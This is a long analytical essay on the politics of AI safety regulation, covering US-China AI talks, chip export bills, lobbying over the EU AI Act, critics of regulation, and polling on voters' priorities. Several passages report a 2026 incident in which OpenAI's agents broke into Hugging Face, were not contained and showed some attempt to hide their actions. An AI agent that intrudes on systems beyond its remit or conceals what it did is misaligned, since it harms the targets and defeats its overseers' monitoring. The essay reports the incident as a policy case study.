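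The declaration was not binding, so signing it would not have slowed any American developer. The race argument therefore explains the American refusal poorly, and a dislike of international rules explains it better. Events at the next summit, in New Delhi in February 2026, fit this explanation. The United States was among more than 80 countries, including Britain and China, that endorsed a declaration built on voluntary measures, but the head of its delegation, Michael Kratsios, said that his government rejected global governance of AI.

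Britain's delay of its own frontier AI law is a clearer case of holding back. The Labour Party's 2024 manifesto promised binding rules for the few companies developing the most powerful models, and the King's Speech that July repeated the plan. More than two years later the government had not introduced a bill. The Guardian reported in February 2025 that ministers had delayed it partly to align with the Trump administration, and in June that they wanted a broader bill that also covered copyright.

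The wish to align with Washington is close to anticipated reaction, although Vance had already made Washington's general view clear. The wish for a broader bill could mean that the bill had become a lower priority, or it could be an ordinary drafting choice. Birhane and colleagues list the delay among government actions that weaken AI regulation, but the delay alone doesn't show whether a company asked for it, because a government that wants American investment has its own reasons to wait.

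### China's rules, and its talks with Washington

China regulates its AI developers, although the race argument usually assumes that it doesn't. Since August 2023, companies that offer generative AI to the Chinese public have had to follow national rules, and services that could influence public opinion have needed a security assessment. Since September 2025, companies have also had to label AI-generated content. Chinese developers therefore have some compliance costs that American ones don't.

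However, these rules mostly control information and do much less to address dangers such as a model escaping its developer's control. They show that Beijing will burden its own industry to protect the party's authority, but not that it would hold back a frontier model to prevent a catastrophe. China also proposed a Global AI Governance Initiative in 2023 and a world AI cooperation organisation in 2025. Both proposals would give China more influence over international rules while placing little burden on its developers, so they are weak evidence that it would accept limits.

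The September 2026 agreement with the United States is better evidence of what both governments will accept. They set up a dialogue on the technology's risks and benefits and a channel for reporting AI incidents to each other. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes the two official texts, which are nearly identical, though the White House wrote "super intelligence" where Beijing wrote "AI".

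US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that he also expected the US and China to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release. Trump had said at the September meeting that he was reluctant to add guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

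When Trump and Xi Jinping met again in Shenzhen on 19 November, they agreed that humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI, according to Bessent. He added that American developers still needed to keep their lead as a defence against "dangerous" Chinese models (AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). China's state news agency said Xi wanted the two countries to keep AI under human control (Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations*, 2026).

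The talks show that rivals can agree on some safety measures while competing. But neither an incident channel nor an exchange of testing methods makes a developer slow down, so even two countries in a prisoner's dilemma could accept both. An agreement to limit training and allow inspections would be much stronger evidence that the governments see the race as an assurance game.

### Nvidia and the chip bills

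Chip exports are a good test of whether companies mean what they say about the race, because acting on it would reduce chip makers' sales. In 2025 the Gain AI Act, from Senator Jim Banks, would have let American companies buy advanced AI chips before Chinese customers could. Eastland reports that Nvidia led a successful lobbying effort, with White House support, to remove the measure from the annual defence bill, although a chip maker that put an American victory first should have found it easy to accept.

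That December the administration agreed to let Nvidia sell its powerful H200 chips to approved Chinese customers in exchange for 25% of the revenue, according to The Business Times' *Nvidia's scandal gives US Congress the mandate to lock in export controls*. Yet in the same month, Trump's executive order against state AI laws treated a race with adversaries as a reason to override safety laws.

A former congressman makes a serious argument in Townhall's *Congress Should Pass a Clean NDAA* (2026) that such sales help the United States. In 1998 he voted to put commercial satellites under the same export rules as missiles. Foreign manufacturers responded by building satellites without American parts, and the American industry suffered. He thinks chip controls will likewise push customers towards Chinese suppliers, and he points out that Huawei shipped 572,000 AI accelerators in China in the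 first half of 2026, up from more than 300,000 a year earlier.

Huawei's growth is evidence for this argument, but Huawei might have grown without the controls, since Beijing wants its own chip industry anyway. Bessent said in November that Chinese customers had ordered few H200s even though they could buy them with a licence. If they are turning down the chips, allowing sales won't keep them dependent on American technology.

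Congress came back to the issue in 2026 with three bills:

- The AI Overwatch Act would block sales to China of chips as good as Nvidia's Blackwell line, one generation ahead of the H200, for at least 18 months. It would also restrict Chinese companies' use of advanced chips in foreign data centers.
- The Chip Security Act would direct the Commerce Department to require tracking of advanced chips sent abroad.
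- The Match Act would tighten limits on chipmaking equipment and press allies to do the same.

*US Congress Eyes Defense Bill to Curb AI Chip Exports to China* (Kasanmascheff, 2026) reports that a House committee advanced an earlier version of the Overwatch bill by 42 votes to 2 in January. By September, Nvidia and its competitor AMD were lobbying the administration to remove or soften the measures in the defence bill, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026).

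Support for the bills grew after reports that US officials suspected a woman close to Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, of working for Chinese intelligence. Huang testified that he never believed she was a spy, and China's foreign ministry called the accusation groundless. In November a House committee chairman released records showing that the Commerce Department had approved nearly 880,000 Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese buyers by May, though none had shipped by then, according to Lau and colleagues. The department also issued a rule, which took effect on the day Trump met Xi in Shenzhen, to stop Chinese developers from renting restricted chips in overseas data centers.

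An industry group that included Nvidia had objected that tracking chips was untested and possibly infeasible. On 30 November, three days before a Senate hearing, Nvidia announced that it would require some foreign customers to install software that can track the location of its processors. The timing suggests that Nvidia could have done this earlier and that political pressure changed its mind, though it may have solved the technical problem in the meantime.

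At the hearing, Huang said the most advanced chips should go to American companies. Banks replied that Huang had called his 2025 bill "detrimental" to the United States, and Huang said he didn't recall that.

Nvidia's public positions have therefore followed its sales fairly closely. Its argument about Huawei could still be right, and Nvidia could believe it sincerely. Anthropic has been more consistent in citing the race with China, since it supports both chip controls and domestic safety rules. But chip controls also weaken Anthropic's Chinese competitors, so its support for them isn't evidence of conviction either.

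### Is the race real?

Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a researcher who studies AI risk, accepts that countries compete over AI but disputes the narrative that China is racing the United States to superintelligence and lasting dominance. According to *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026), he concludes that this narrative was constructed and promoted almost entirely by "US-associated actors". The paper adds that China might start racing if it came to believe the narrative. In the assurance game, a government that constantly hears its rival talk about winning will have less trust that the rival will hold back, and may race for that reason alone.

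Critics also complain about how people use the story of an AI race. The AI Now Institute says that industry and national security figures increasingly use it to resist rules on competition and data privacy as well. Samm Sacks of New America, a think tank, says it is "an open secret" in Washington that adding the word "China" to a proposal gets it done. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, which quotes her, accepts that some advocates sincerely believe in the race, while others want contracts, looser rules or investment returns.

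The case that the race is real rests on what China does. In 2017 its government set a goal of leading the world in AI by 2030. Ó hÉigeartaigh himself wrote with Stephen Cave in *An AI race for strategic advantage* (2018) that race rhetoric "also reflects real shifts in strategy", and they gave China's ambitions as an example. Since then Huawei has expanded its chip production, and Bessent says that cyberattackers are using Chinese models.

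This evidence shows a contest over technology, markets and military power. It is weaker evidence of a race to superintelligence, because a government could want all three without planning to build a system that surpasses people at everything. An ordinary technology contest gives the United States a reason to avoid expensive safety rules, but not to accept a substantial risk of catastrophe to get the technology a few months earlier.

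Race messages may also persuade people less than politicians assume. For *AI policy and U.S.-China relations*, a survey published in 2019, GovAI told Americans that an AI arms race was beginning, then showed some of them one of three short news articles. One urged the United States to invest heavily to stay ahead of China. The other two warned that an arms race could cause a catastrophic war, one quoting Elon Musk on the danger and the other quoting Stephen Hawking on humanity's common interest.

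Respondents then said whether the country should invest more in military AI, and whether it should cooperate with China even if that meant giving up some advantages. The nationalist article barely changed their answers. The article quoting Musk reduced support for military investment by 27%. Without such a warning, people tended to support both policies and saw little conflict between them. The experiment is old, and it asked about weapons and cooperation, so it doesn't show whether messages about an AI race turn people against safety laws.

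A more recent poll presented voters with that trade-off directly but did not test different messages. Change Research's *Voters Prioritize AI Safety (Even If It Means Falling Behind China)* reports that in April 2026 a majority of American voters chose stricter AI rules even if China might take the lead as a result. Because respondents had to choose a side, the result does not show how much they care about the issue.

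### How Europe weakened its own law

The European Union's AI Act began in 2021 as a law about uses of AI, such as software that ranks job applicants. Lawmakers later added duties for general-purpose models, and companies and governments fought mainly over those.

In September 2022 OpenAI privately sent EU officials a paper arguing that GPT-3 was not a high-risk system in itself, although people could put it to high-risk uses. Time magazine obtained the paper and published its contents in June 2023, a month after Sam Altman had asked the US Senate for licensing of the most capable models. The two positions are compatible, since a company could want licences for future models and light duties for GPT-3, although the contrast looks bad for OpenAI. Altman also said in May 2023 that OpenAI might leave Europe if it could not comply with the EU's AI Act, but he withdrew the threat within days.

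In November 2023, France, Germany and Italy nearly stopped the rules on general-purpose models. They proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, with no penalties at first. France wanted to protect Mistral, a Paris company founded that April, and Germany had its own developer, Aleph Alpha. Mistral argued that the law should regulate applications rather than the underlying models. Cédric O, France's digital minister until May 2022, was one of Mistral's advisers and shareholders.

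The three governments got only part of what they wanted. The compromise of December 2023 required all developers of general-purpose models to document them, with exceptions for open models. Developers of the largest models, presumed to be those trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, also had to assess and reduce serious risks and report incidents. Two months after the deal, Mistral announced a partnership with Microsoft, which angered members of the European Parliament who had heard that lighter rules would protect Europe's independence from American companies.

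The Act left the details to a code of practice, which independent experts drafted with comments from companies and civil society groups. Birhane and colleagues report that successive drafts weakened the code until protections for human rights became optional. But the final safety chapter of July 2025 still required signatories to address the risks of weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control, so the changes weakened protection against discrimination more than protection against catastrophe.

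OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed the code. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the safety chapter, and Meta refused to sign, saying that the code went beyond the Act. The US government had objected to the code in a letter to the European Commission in April.

On 3 July 2025 the heads of more than 40 European companies, including Airbus, ASML and Mistral, asked the European Commission to "stop the clock" on the AI Act for two years. The Commission said there would be no pause, but four months later it proposed delaying part of the Act, in a package called the digital omnibus.

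The omnibus took effect in July 2026. It delayed the duties for high-risk systems such as hiring software from August 2026 to December 2027, and those for AI built into products such as medical devices to August 2028, according to The National Law Review. It left in force the duties for general-purpose models, which are Europe's main rules on frontier models and had applied since August 2025.

### Company pressure and governments' own aims

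Companies tried to change the Act. TechCentral.ie's *AI firms flex lobbying muscle on both side of Atlantic* (2026) cites a study by two watchdog groups that puts the technology industry's spending on EU lobbying at €151 million in 2025, 55% more than in 2021. But that total covers many laws and companies, and European governments had their own reasons to want lighter rules.

France is the strongest case for company influence. In May 2022, when it chaired the member states' negotiations, France proposed duties for general-purpose AI. By November 2023 it was resisting them, and the main changes in between were the arrival of ChatGPT and Mistral. A former minister was advising Mistral, and its co-founder Arthur Mensch had close ties to President Emmanuel Macron. Even so, Macron might have defended a French competitor to OpenAI without being asked, so Mistral's existence may have mattered more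 than its lobbying.

Italy took the same position, although it had no developer of similar importance. A wish to attract investment or stay on good terms with France and Germany explains this better than lobbying by a domestic company. Birhane and colleagues also report that German authorities discussed withdrawing laws to keep the country attractive to technology companies. A government that already wants to attract these companies may need lobbyists only to tell it which laws to withdraw.

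The omnibus has at least three plausible causes. The companies' letter preceded it, and critics say the Commission adopted the industry's demand to "simplify" the law. But Mario Draghi, a former Italian prime minister, had warned in a 2024 report for the Commission that regulation was holding back European technology, and the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen, had made competitiveness a priority. The Commission explained the omnibus by saying, correctly, that the technical standards companies needed for compliance were late. Late standards justify a delay for high-risk systems but don't require one for general-purpose models, and the omnibus delayed the rules for the first group and not the second.

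From August 2026, the Act lets the Commission fine developers of general-purpose models, and how it uses this power will help to distinguish these motives. If it fines American companies but not Mistral for similar failures, the main motive is probably to protect European industry. If it fines nobody, fear of American retaliation, company lobbying and a shortage of staff would all remain possible explanations.

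## Principled and ideological objections

Some opponents of AI safety rules would object even if every country adopted them, because they think the rules are wrong in principle or would do more harm than good. By contrast, a government that worries about falling behind might accept a rule if its rivals had to follow it too. The principled opponents include venture capitalists, law professors and critics of the AI industry, who often oppose the same bill for incompatible reasons.

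### Lives lost to delay

Marc Andreessen of Andreessen Horowitz wrote in his October 2023 "Techno-Optimist Manifesto" that AI could prevent many common causes of death, from car crashes to pandemics, and that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives". He called allowing such preventable deaths "a form of murder", according to TechRadar's *Quote of the day by Netscape founder Marc Andreessen*.

Effective accelerationism, an online movement that began in 2022, goes further. Its best-known founder, the physicist Guillaume Verdon, argued under the name Beff Jezos that the growth of intelligence follows from the laws of physics and that people should speed it up. Andreessen listed Beff Jezos among the "patron saints" of techno-optimism.

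The best argument for this position is that officials have a reason to be too cautious. The public blames them if they allow a model that harms someone, but nobody knows whose life a delayed medicine would have saved.

404 Media's *Marc Andreesen Manifesto Says AI Regulation Is a Form of Murder* objected that Andreessen was arguing against a straw man, and Fortune (2023) asked whether anyone was seriously calling for slower AI in medicine. Few people were, but a pause like the one in the Sanders bill would delay general-purpose models that medical researchers also use. A requirement to publish a risk plan would delay those models very little.

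Fortune also asked about the lives AI might end. If a year's delay led to 100,000 deaths, that would be one in 80,000 of the world's eight billion people. The delay would still save more lives than it lost, on average, if it cut the chance of human extinction by more than 0.00125 percentage points. Andreessen's argument therefore works against a pause only if the danger is close to zero or a delay would do almost nothing to reduce it. Evidence on either point should matter to someone who is counting lives, but less to an accelerationist who values the growth of intelligence for its own sake.

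### Who should need permission

Adam Thierer, the policy analyst who wrote *Permissionless Innovation* (2014), thinks people should be free to try new technologies by default, and that those who want restrictions should first show serious harm. He criticises policy guided by "fear of hypothetical worst-case scenarios".

Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, quotes that line and makes a legal case for the same view. He points to earlier panics over the printing press, elevators and comic books, and argues that general laws on injury, fraud and contract can handle AI as they handled those. He also argues that legislators can't know how a fast-moving technology will develop, that large companies will shape the rules they write, and that agencies are slow to update them.

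General law usually applies after someone has been hurt, so it suits ordinary harms better than the ones frontier safety bills address, which could cost more than a company can pay. If courts repeatedly failed to compensate people injured by AI systems, that should count against Dickinson's view, while a few well-decided cases would support it.

Dean Ball, a policy writer, takes the danger of AI seriously but distrusts a single government regulator. In *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence*, Ball (2025) accepts that punishing misuse afterwards is not enough. Under that approach, if AI agents committed 10,000 frauds in a day, the police would have to pursue each one, while the developer would have little duty to prevent more.

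Ball's distrust comes from public-choice economics, which studies officials, politicians and lobbyists as people with their own incentives. He accepts the usual worry that AI companies would capture a regulator, but he also worries that lawyers, doctors, teachers and others whose professions AI threatens could all lobby one agency for rules that protect their work, such as a requirement that a licensed professional check what a model produces. He also doubts that Congress would fund the agency properly. The bureau that enforces chip export controls often has bipartisan support, yet it lacks money and uses outdated computers.

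He proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers who volunteer. Certified developers would gain protection from lawsuits over their customers' misuse of their models. California's original SB 813 had a similar design.

The main risk, as with Illinois's auditors, is that certifiers would compete for business by being lenient. Ball includes safeguards against this, and government oversight might help. But the R Street Institute, which also favours private governance, cites credit-rating agencies as an example of how it can work. Before the 2008 financial crisis, sellers of mortgage securities paid those agencies, which gave top ratings to securities that later collapsed.

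The protection from lawsuits adds to the problem because developers would bear a smaller share of any damage. The certifier's standards would then have to replace lawsuits as the incentive to prevent damage. Ball wants different approaches to compete in practice, so a trial run in which certifiers never refused a large client should change his mind.

### The defence of open models

Supporters of open-weight models say that publishing weights lets outsiders study a model, stops a few companies from controlling the technology, and gives defenders the same tools as attackers. An example of the last point came in July 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reports that Hugging Face could not defend itself with leading American models because of their limits on hacking, so it used Chinese ones. The Trump administration had required those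 limits.

Nvidia and other companies soon published a letter arguing that open models strengthen defence, though they acknowledged the main drawback, that a developer can't control weights after releasing them. The Hugging Face example supports open models less than it seems to, because the company only needed a model that would help a defender. American developers could have provided one by giving vetted security teams fuller access, without publishing any weights.

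Both sides could settle much of the dispute over open models by measuring marginal risk, meaning what an attacker can do with an open model but not with existing tools. Ball judged in 2025 that the benefits of the most capable open models probably outweighed their marginal risks, but he said this could change with later models. An attack that depended on an open model, and that defenders with the same model could not stop, would be strong evidence that the balance had shifted.

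### AI as a normal technology

Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor set out the most developed alternative to controlling models in *AI as Normal Technology*, an April 2025 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. They use "normal" to mean comparable to electricity, which transformed society over decades. Narayanan has since said in Persuasion's *Arvind Narayanan on Why AI Isn't All That Revolutionary* that existential risk is a valid worry and that he is glad people research it.

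Narayanan and Kapoor call catastrophic misalignment, in which an AI system causes disaster by acting against its developer's or user's intent, a "speculative" risk. They think research could show that the risk is zero. In early 2025, for example, astronomers gave an asteroid a 2% chance of hitting the Earth in 2032, and further measurement settled whether it would. But astronomers could wait safely because the asteroid's path didn't depend on them, whereas AI developers keep building more capable systems while the research goes on.

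Their case against restricting models is stronger. A request for a persuasive email can look the same whether it comes from a marketer or a criminal, so they would put the main defences outside the model, in email filters, secure browsers and staff training. Against biological weapons, they would screen orders for synthetic DNA and track dangerous materials. These defences, which they call resilience, work whichever model an attacker uses, whereas a policy of limiting powerful models to a few organisations fails as soon as someone leaks one or finds a cheaper way to train another.

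Some critics object that a liberal state should not restrict people's freedom on the basis of contested beliefs. In their experience, many scholars and advocates opposed SB 1047 because they thought the government was exceeding its authority, while some companies opposed it out of self-interest.

*Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (May 2026) replies to the writer Derek Thompson, who shared its view of AI's economic effects but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary regulation. The paper notes that the government once restricted encryption software because criminals might use it, and that encryption later became the basis of online banking. It estimates that open models lag the best closed ones by only a few months, so restrictions would gain little time, and that time would help only if governments used it to strengthen defences.

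The AI Futures Project's *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes six claims made in *AI as Normal Technology*, including that people can control advanced AI without first aligning it (giving it the right goals). The essay *AI Is Not Normal Technology* rejects that paper's premise but suggests that its policies may be right anyway, because slowing down its defences would be too risky for the United States.

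Narayanan and Kapoor support many AI safety measures, including transparency rules, incident reports and protection for whistleblowers, but oppose licences for building models and bans on open weights. They note that people who disagree about almost everything else in AI support transparency and audits, yet as of May 2026 Narayanan and Kapoor had seen no concrete federal action on either. They say this is because American government has too many points where someone can block a policy, and because resilience requires many agencies to cooperate. Principled disagreement is therefore a poor explanation for the lack of federal transparency rules.

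### Present harms and talk of extinction

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist, and Émile Torres, a philosopher, also criticise the AI safety movement. In *The TESCREAL Bundle* (2024), they argue that fear of extinction by AI and hope for an AI utopia come from the same set of ideologies, which they trace partly to eugenics. In their view, both lead people to treat building an all-purpose AI as the most important project in the world, while companies exploit data labellers and sell systems that discriminate. They want engineers to build systems for defined tasks instead, because nobody can test a system properly without knowing what it is for.

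These critics want more regulation of AI companies, but they may still weaken support for a frontier safety bill by persuading people that it addresses the wrong harms. Talking Points Memo's *Trying to Make Sense of the AI Experts* makes a milder version of the criticism. It complains of a "rationalist" subculture that imagines human extinction, but warns against dismissing the safety concerns.

The argument that concern about extinction distracts from discrimination assumes that legislators have too little time for both. Colorado weakened its discrimination law in 2026 while other states were passing frontier safety laws, but direct attacks on the law by business groups and the Justice Department explain this better than competition for attention does. Comparing legislatures could test the argument. If discrimination bills don't become rarer where legislators take up frontier safety, the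 two causes probably aren't competing.

### Evidence before rules

Many of these critics say legislators should wait for evidence of danger before regulating. This is reasonable when a rule is expensive and waiting will produce the evidence.

Suppose a safety rule costs $100 million a year and would prevent $2 billion of expected harm a year if a certain danger is real. The rule is worth adopting only if the chance of this exceeds 5% (100 ÷ 2,000). Suppose also that a reporting law costs $5 million and would show within a year whether the danger is real. If it is, the state would adopt the rule and gain a net $1.9 billion the following year, so the reporting law is worth its cost at any chance above about 0.26% (5 ÷ 1,900). Someone who puts the chance at 2% should oppose the rule and support the reporting law.

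Narayanan and Kapoor object that nobody has a sound basis for such probabilities, since there are no similar past events to count. But the range between 0.26% and 5% is wide, so a rough guess may be enough. Narayanan and Kapoor reach the same conclusion without the calculation, recommending "evidence-seeking policies" that gather information on how people use AI and how it fails.

In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025), Stephen Casper and colleagues explain how the demand for more evidence can become a way to delay. Tobacco companies in the 1960s and fossil fuel companies in the 1980s asked for more evidence to put off regulation. Casper and colleagues add that a high standard of proof leads governments to neglect the risks that are hardest to study. They conclude that the first rules should help people find and study AI's risks.

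AI companies hold much of the evidence. After the Hugging Face break-in, Helen Toner of Georgetown University called on OpenAI to share far more detail (Forlini, *AI executives demand OpenAI release more details*, 2026). OpenAI published *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* on 26 August, more than six weeks after the attack. Under the FRONTIER Act's deadline for incident reports, the Commerce Department would have received an account much sooner.

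A person who sincerely wants evidence first should be willing to say what evidence would be enough and should support cheap ways to collect it. Narayanan and Kapoor meet both conditions. Andreessen Horowitz does less well, since it opposed New York's RAISE Act, which is largely a reporting law. However, the firm's main objection was that states should not regulate how companies build models, and evidence of danger would not answer that objection.

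### What the agent incidents changed

The break-in and similar incidents in 2026 bear on several of these views.

| Claim | Bearing of the 2026 incidents |
|---|---|
| Companies will control their AI because poorly controlled AI is bad business | Against: OpenAI did not contain its agents |
| A system has to behave well in minor tasks before anyone trusts it with important ones | Mixed: the agents did damage during the testing itself |
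| Warning signs will appear before a catastrophe | For, so far |
| Open models help defenders | For, in one case |
| Existing law can deal with the harm | Unsettled until courts have ruled on such cases |

The clearest change of mind came from Kapoor and Narayanan (2026), in *The AI-as-Normal-Technology view of loss-of-control incidents*. They wrote in September that they had paid too little attention to dangers during development and testing, been too confident that companies would take basic precautions, and underestimated how quickly AI could improve at hacking. They now want companies held liable for what their agents do and standards set for how AI companies are run.

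They kept their main thesis and argued that the incidents showed warnings arrive early, because the agents' behaviour became public while they were still far from causing serious harm and bad at hiding what they had done. This is a fair reading, but Platformer reported that OpenAI took several days to notice the attack, and an agent that leaves evidence is easy to catch only if someone is monitoring it.

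Others changed their views less. Platformer's columnist, whose fiancé works at Anthropic, described readers who dismissed the break-in as marketing or said there was nothing to worry about because a program has no intentions. Techdirt's *AI Agents Are Not Going "Rogue"* (2026) also objected to describing software as if it were a person. That objection is useful because the word "rogue" can distract from the company's responsibility, but a break-in does the same damage whether or not the software intended anything.

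### Left and right against preemption

Attitudes to AI regulation don't follow party lines, and the fight over state laws has divided both parties. On the right, libertarians usually want power to stay with the states, but many make an exception for AI. Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, for example, argues against a patchwork of state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Debate In Congress’s Hands* (2026).

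Populist Republicans distrust technology companies more than they distrust state governments. In 2025, Senator Marsha Blackburn of Tennessee negotiated with Ted Cruz to shorten a proposed moratorium on state AI laws, then abandoned the deal because she thought it would let Big Tech exploit "kids, creators, and conservatives". Her state had recently passed a law to protect musicians from AI copies of their voices. Representative Marjorie Taylor Greene called the moratorium a violation of states' rights. She admitted that she had voted for the budget bill without knowing the moratorium was in it.

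On the left, unions and consumer groups oppose preemption because they want to keep state protections for workers, privacy and civil rights. Some would welcome a federal law stricter than the states' own, which a firm believer in states' rights would oppose. Some Democrats worry more about driving the industry away, as Governors Newsom and Polis did when they criticised bills in their own states.

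Opponents of preemption can therefore win a vote together and still disagree about what should come next. A Republican who wants to protect children online and a Democrat who wants to protect workers may both defend state laws even if neither wants a frontier safety law.

### Belief or interest?

Andreessen's views suit his firm, which profits when AI start-ups grow quickly. Verdon runs a company that designs AI chips. The *Techno-Optimist Manifesto* article on Kris Yotam's wiki cites a New York Times report that President Biden's proposed tax on billionaires led Andreessen to support Trump. That is evidence of self-interest in his choice of party, but he could have believed in faster technological progress anyway.

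Ball published his plan before he joined OpenAI, which would benefit from the plan's protection against lawsuits. The timing is some evidence that he believed in the plan, though companies tend to hire people who already agree with them.

Better evidence of sincerity comes from people who acted against their own interests. Gebru left Google in 2020 after a dispute over a paper on the dangers of large language models. She says the company fired her, and Google said she had resigned. Kapoor and Narayanan are writing a book based on their thesis, which gives them a reason to defend it, yet they published a list of their mistakes.

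OpenAI signed the Nvidia letter defending open models while reportedly lobbying for restrictions on Chinese ones. Someone could hold both views on security grounds, but they also match the company's interest in weakening its competitors.

Academics without an obvious financial stake hold versions of most of these views, so money can't be the only reason the views exist, though it probably affects which ones politicians hear. Dickinson made his case in a law journal, while Andreessen and his firm are the main funders of Leading the Future. That spending doesn't show whether they are acting on belief or financial interest, because light AI rules serve both. If Andreessen backed a candidate who opposed AI regulation but wanted to raise his taxes, that would be stronger evidence of belief.

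## Public opinion, and the attention of voters and legislators

Most American voters tell pollsters that they want stricter rules on AI, yet by early December 2026 Congress had passed no frontier AI safety law. One reason is that most bills need 60 votes to advance in the Senate. Another is that few people base their vote on AI policy.

### What Americans tell pollsters

In an August 2024 Pew survey, 58% of American adults worried more that the government would not go far enough in regulating AI, and 21% worried more that it would go too far. Support for rules looks at least as strong in the autumn 2026 polls in the table, whose figures come from AP's *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, WSHU's *AI safety, data centers emerge as issues for voters, poll finds* (2026), The Pulse of NH's *Most Americans say AI is bad for society, oppose more data centers* and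 NDTV Profit.

| Poll | Subject | Answers |
|---|---|---|
| AP-NORC | Speed of AI development | 64% "too fast", 27% "about right", 8% "too slow" |
| AP-NORC | Government ensuring that AI stays under human control | About 80% "extremely" or "very" important |
| Quinnipiac | A candidate who supports stricter guardrails | Nearly three-quarters more likely to vote for them |
| ABC News/Washington Post/Ipsos | AI's effect on society | 57% bad, 42% good |
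| NBC exit poll | Whether AI will harm or help society more | Two-thirds harm |

Some of these questions make the cautious answer easy to give. Tim Malloy of Quinnipiac described the choice as one between a candidate who is "into the guardrails" and one who is "more go, go, go". Hardly anyone would tell an interviewer that human control of AI doesn't matter. The questions also don't mention audits, fines or delayed products, so a voter could give the cautious answer every time and still dislike the FRONTIER Act. In the Change Research poll, which did mention a drawback, a majority chose stricter rules even if China might take the lead.

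### Why a majority may not get its law

In a hypothetical district of 100,000 voters, 70,000 support an audit law and 20,000 oppose it. Only 1% of the supporters (700 people) would change their vote over the law, compared with 5% of the opponents (1,000 people). A legislator who backs it therefore gains 700 votes and loses 1,000, although supporters outnumber opponents by more than three to one.

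Anthony Downs's *An Economic Theory of Democracy* (1957) explains why so few people would learn enough about a law on AI audits to base their vote on it. Suppose the law is worth $2 a year to each of 260 million American adults. A voter has a 1 in 100,000 chance of deciding her local race, and her representative has a 1 in 1,000 chance of deciding whether the law passes. Her expected gain from choosing the right candidate is then a tiny fraction of a cent, in return for an hour spent reading about AI audits. Downs concluded that voters in her position do better to stay uninformed, an idea known as rational ignorance.

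Many voters also care about other people, so they would count the law's total benefit of $520 million. A 1 in 100 million chance of securing that benefit is worth $5.20, still probably less than an hour of a voter's time. If the law would prevent $10 billion of harm, the same chance would be worth $100, enough to justify an hour of reading. But she can't know which figure is closer to the truth until she has done the reading.

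Mancur Olson's *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) is about which groups organise to pursue their shared interests. If an AI safety law cost five developers $40 million a year each and benefited each adult by $2, every developer would have a reason to spend millions fighting it. An adult won't pay for a stamp to write to her legislator over $2, particularly since she would get the $2 anyway if others campaigned. The law could therefore fail even though it would do $520 million of good at a cost of $200 million.

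In *The Politics of Regulation* (1980), the political scientist James Q. Wilson turned this into a scheme with four cases.

| | Benefits go to a few | Benefits go to many |
|---|---|---|
| **Costs fall on a few** | Interest-group politics: both sides organise, as in a town's fight over a data center | Entrepreneurial politics: the law needs a campaigner or a scandal, as with a frontier safety law |
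| **Costs fall on many** | Client politics: the beneficiaries usually win quietly, as with a tax break for data centers | Majoritarian politics: the outcome depends on whether people think the policy is worth it, as with state pensions |

Laws of the entrepreneurial kind do pass. Ralph Nader's campaign for car safety succeeded in 1966, helped by the discovery that General Motors had hired detectives to investigate him. Under Wilson's scheme, AI safety laws can therefore pass too, but they will depend on people like Scott Wiener and on events like the Hugging Face break-in.

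AI also fits Olson's theory imperfectly, because Anthropic, which would bear some of the costs of regulation, has paid for much of the campaign in favor of it. The theory fits lobbying in Washington better, because most of the lobbyists working on AI there still represent companies or their trade groups.

### Prompted and unprompted answers

How much voters appear to care about AI depends heavily on how pollsters ask. In Pew Research Center's *Economy Ranks as Top Issue in Midterms for All Voters* (2026), 44% of registered voters called AI "very important" to their vote, compared with 84% for the economy. That put AI eleventh of 16 issues, just above the size of the federal government.

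In the July questionnaire from Gallup (2026), interviewers ask, "What do you think is the most important problem facing this country today?", without offering a list of answers, and then sort the responses into categories. The category closest to AI is "Advancement of computers/technology". Fewer than 0.5% of respondents gave an answer in that category in July, or fewer than six people out of 1,200. The figure was 1% in August and September, according to Gallup's *Most Important Problem*, while 30% named the government or poor leadership in September.

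Both results can be true because the polls asked different kinds of question. Pew's respondents could call any number of issues very important, and the percentages add up to 823, so the average voter gave that answer for about eight of the 16. Gallup's respondents named about 1.3 problems each. A voter can easily consider an issue very important without it being one of the first two that come to mind. Open questions also divide answers among many issues, so each gets a small share. According to UA.News' *War with Iran ranks among key US midterm issues*, government ethics came second in an open Pew question with only 9%, while an Emerson poll that offered voters a set of issues put AI regulation just behind immigration and gasoline prices.

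Gallup's figure also understates concern about AI. Someone who fears that a chatbot will take their job may well answer "jobs", which Gallup would count under unemployment. Gallup asks about problems facing the country "today", which discourages people from naming a disaster that might happen in five years.

Voters have noticed AI. In a June 2026 poll by the consultancy Narrative Strategies, 48% said they had recently heard "a lot" about it, compared with 36% for health care costs. For most of them, then, AI's low salience looks more like low priority than inattention. They may still be inattentive to audits or incident reports, since a person can hear about AI every day without hearing about either.

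The exit polls of November 2026 also used prompts. Nazzaro and Frazin report in *Voters fiercely reject data centers* that 23% of voters in the NBC poll called the subject "crucial" to their vote for Congress and another 33% called it a "major" factor, for the widely quoted total of 56%. They describe the subject as data centers, while other accounts describe it as "AI and data centers" and CBS News' *Data centers were not winners in the 2026 elections* describes it as "AI data centers". The 56% is therefore an upper limit on the share who voted with AI safety in mind, and is probably far above the true figure.

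### Electricity bills, water and distrust

Data centers quickly became a national issue. Brookings cites a September 2025 poll in which 44% of Americans supported building them and 42% were opposed. By June 2026, 64% disagreed that building them rapidly was mainly a good thing, according to Reuters (2026). The two polls asked different questions, so opinion may have shifted less than it appears, but later polls also found large majorities against construction.

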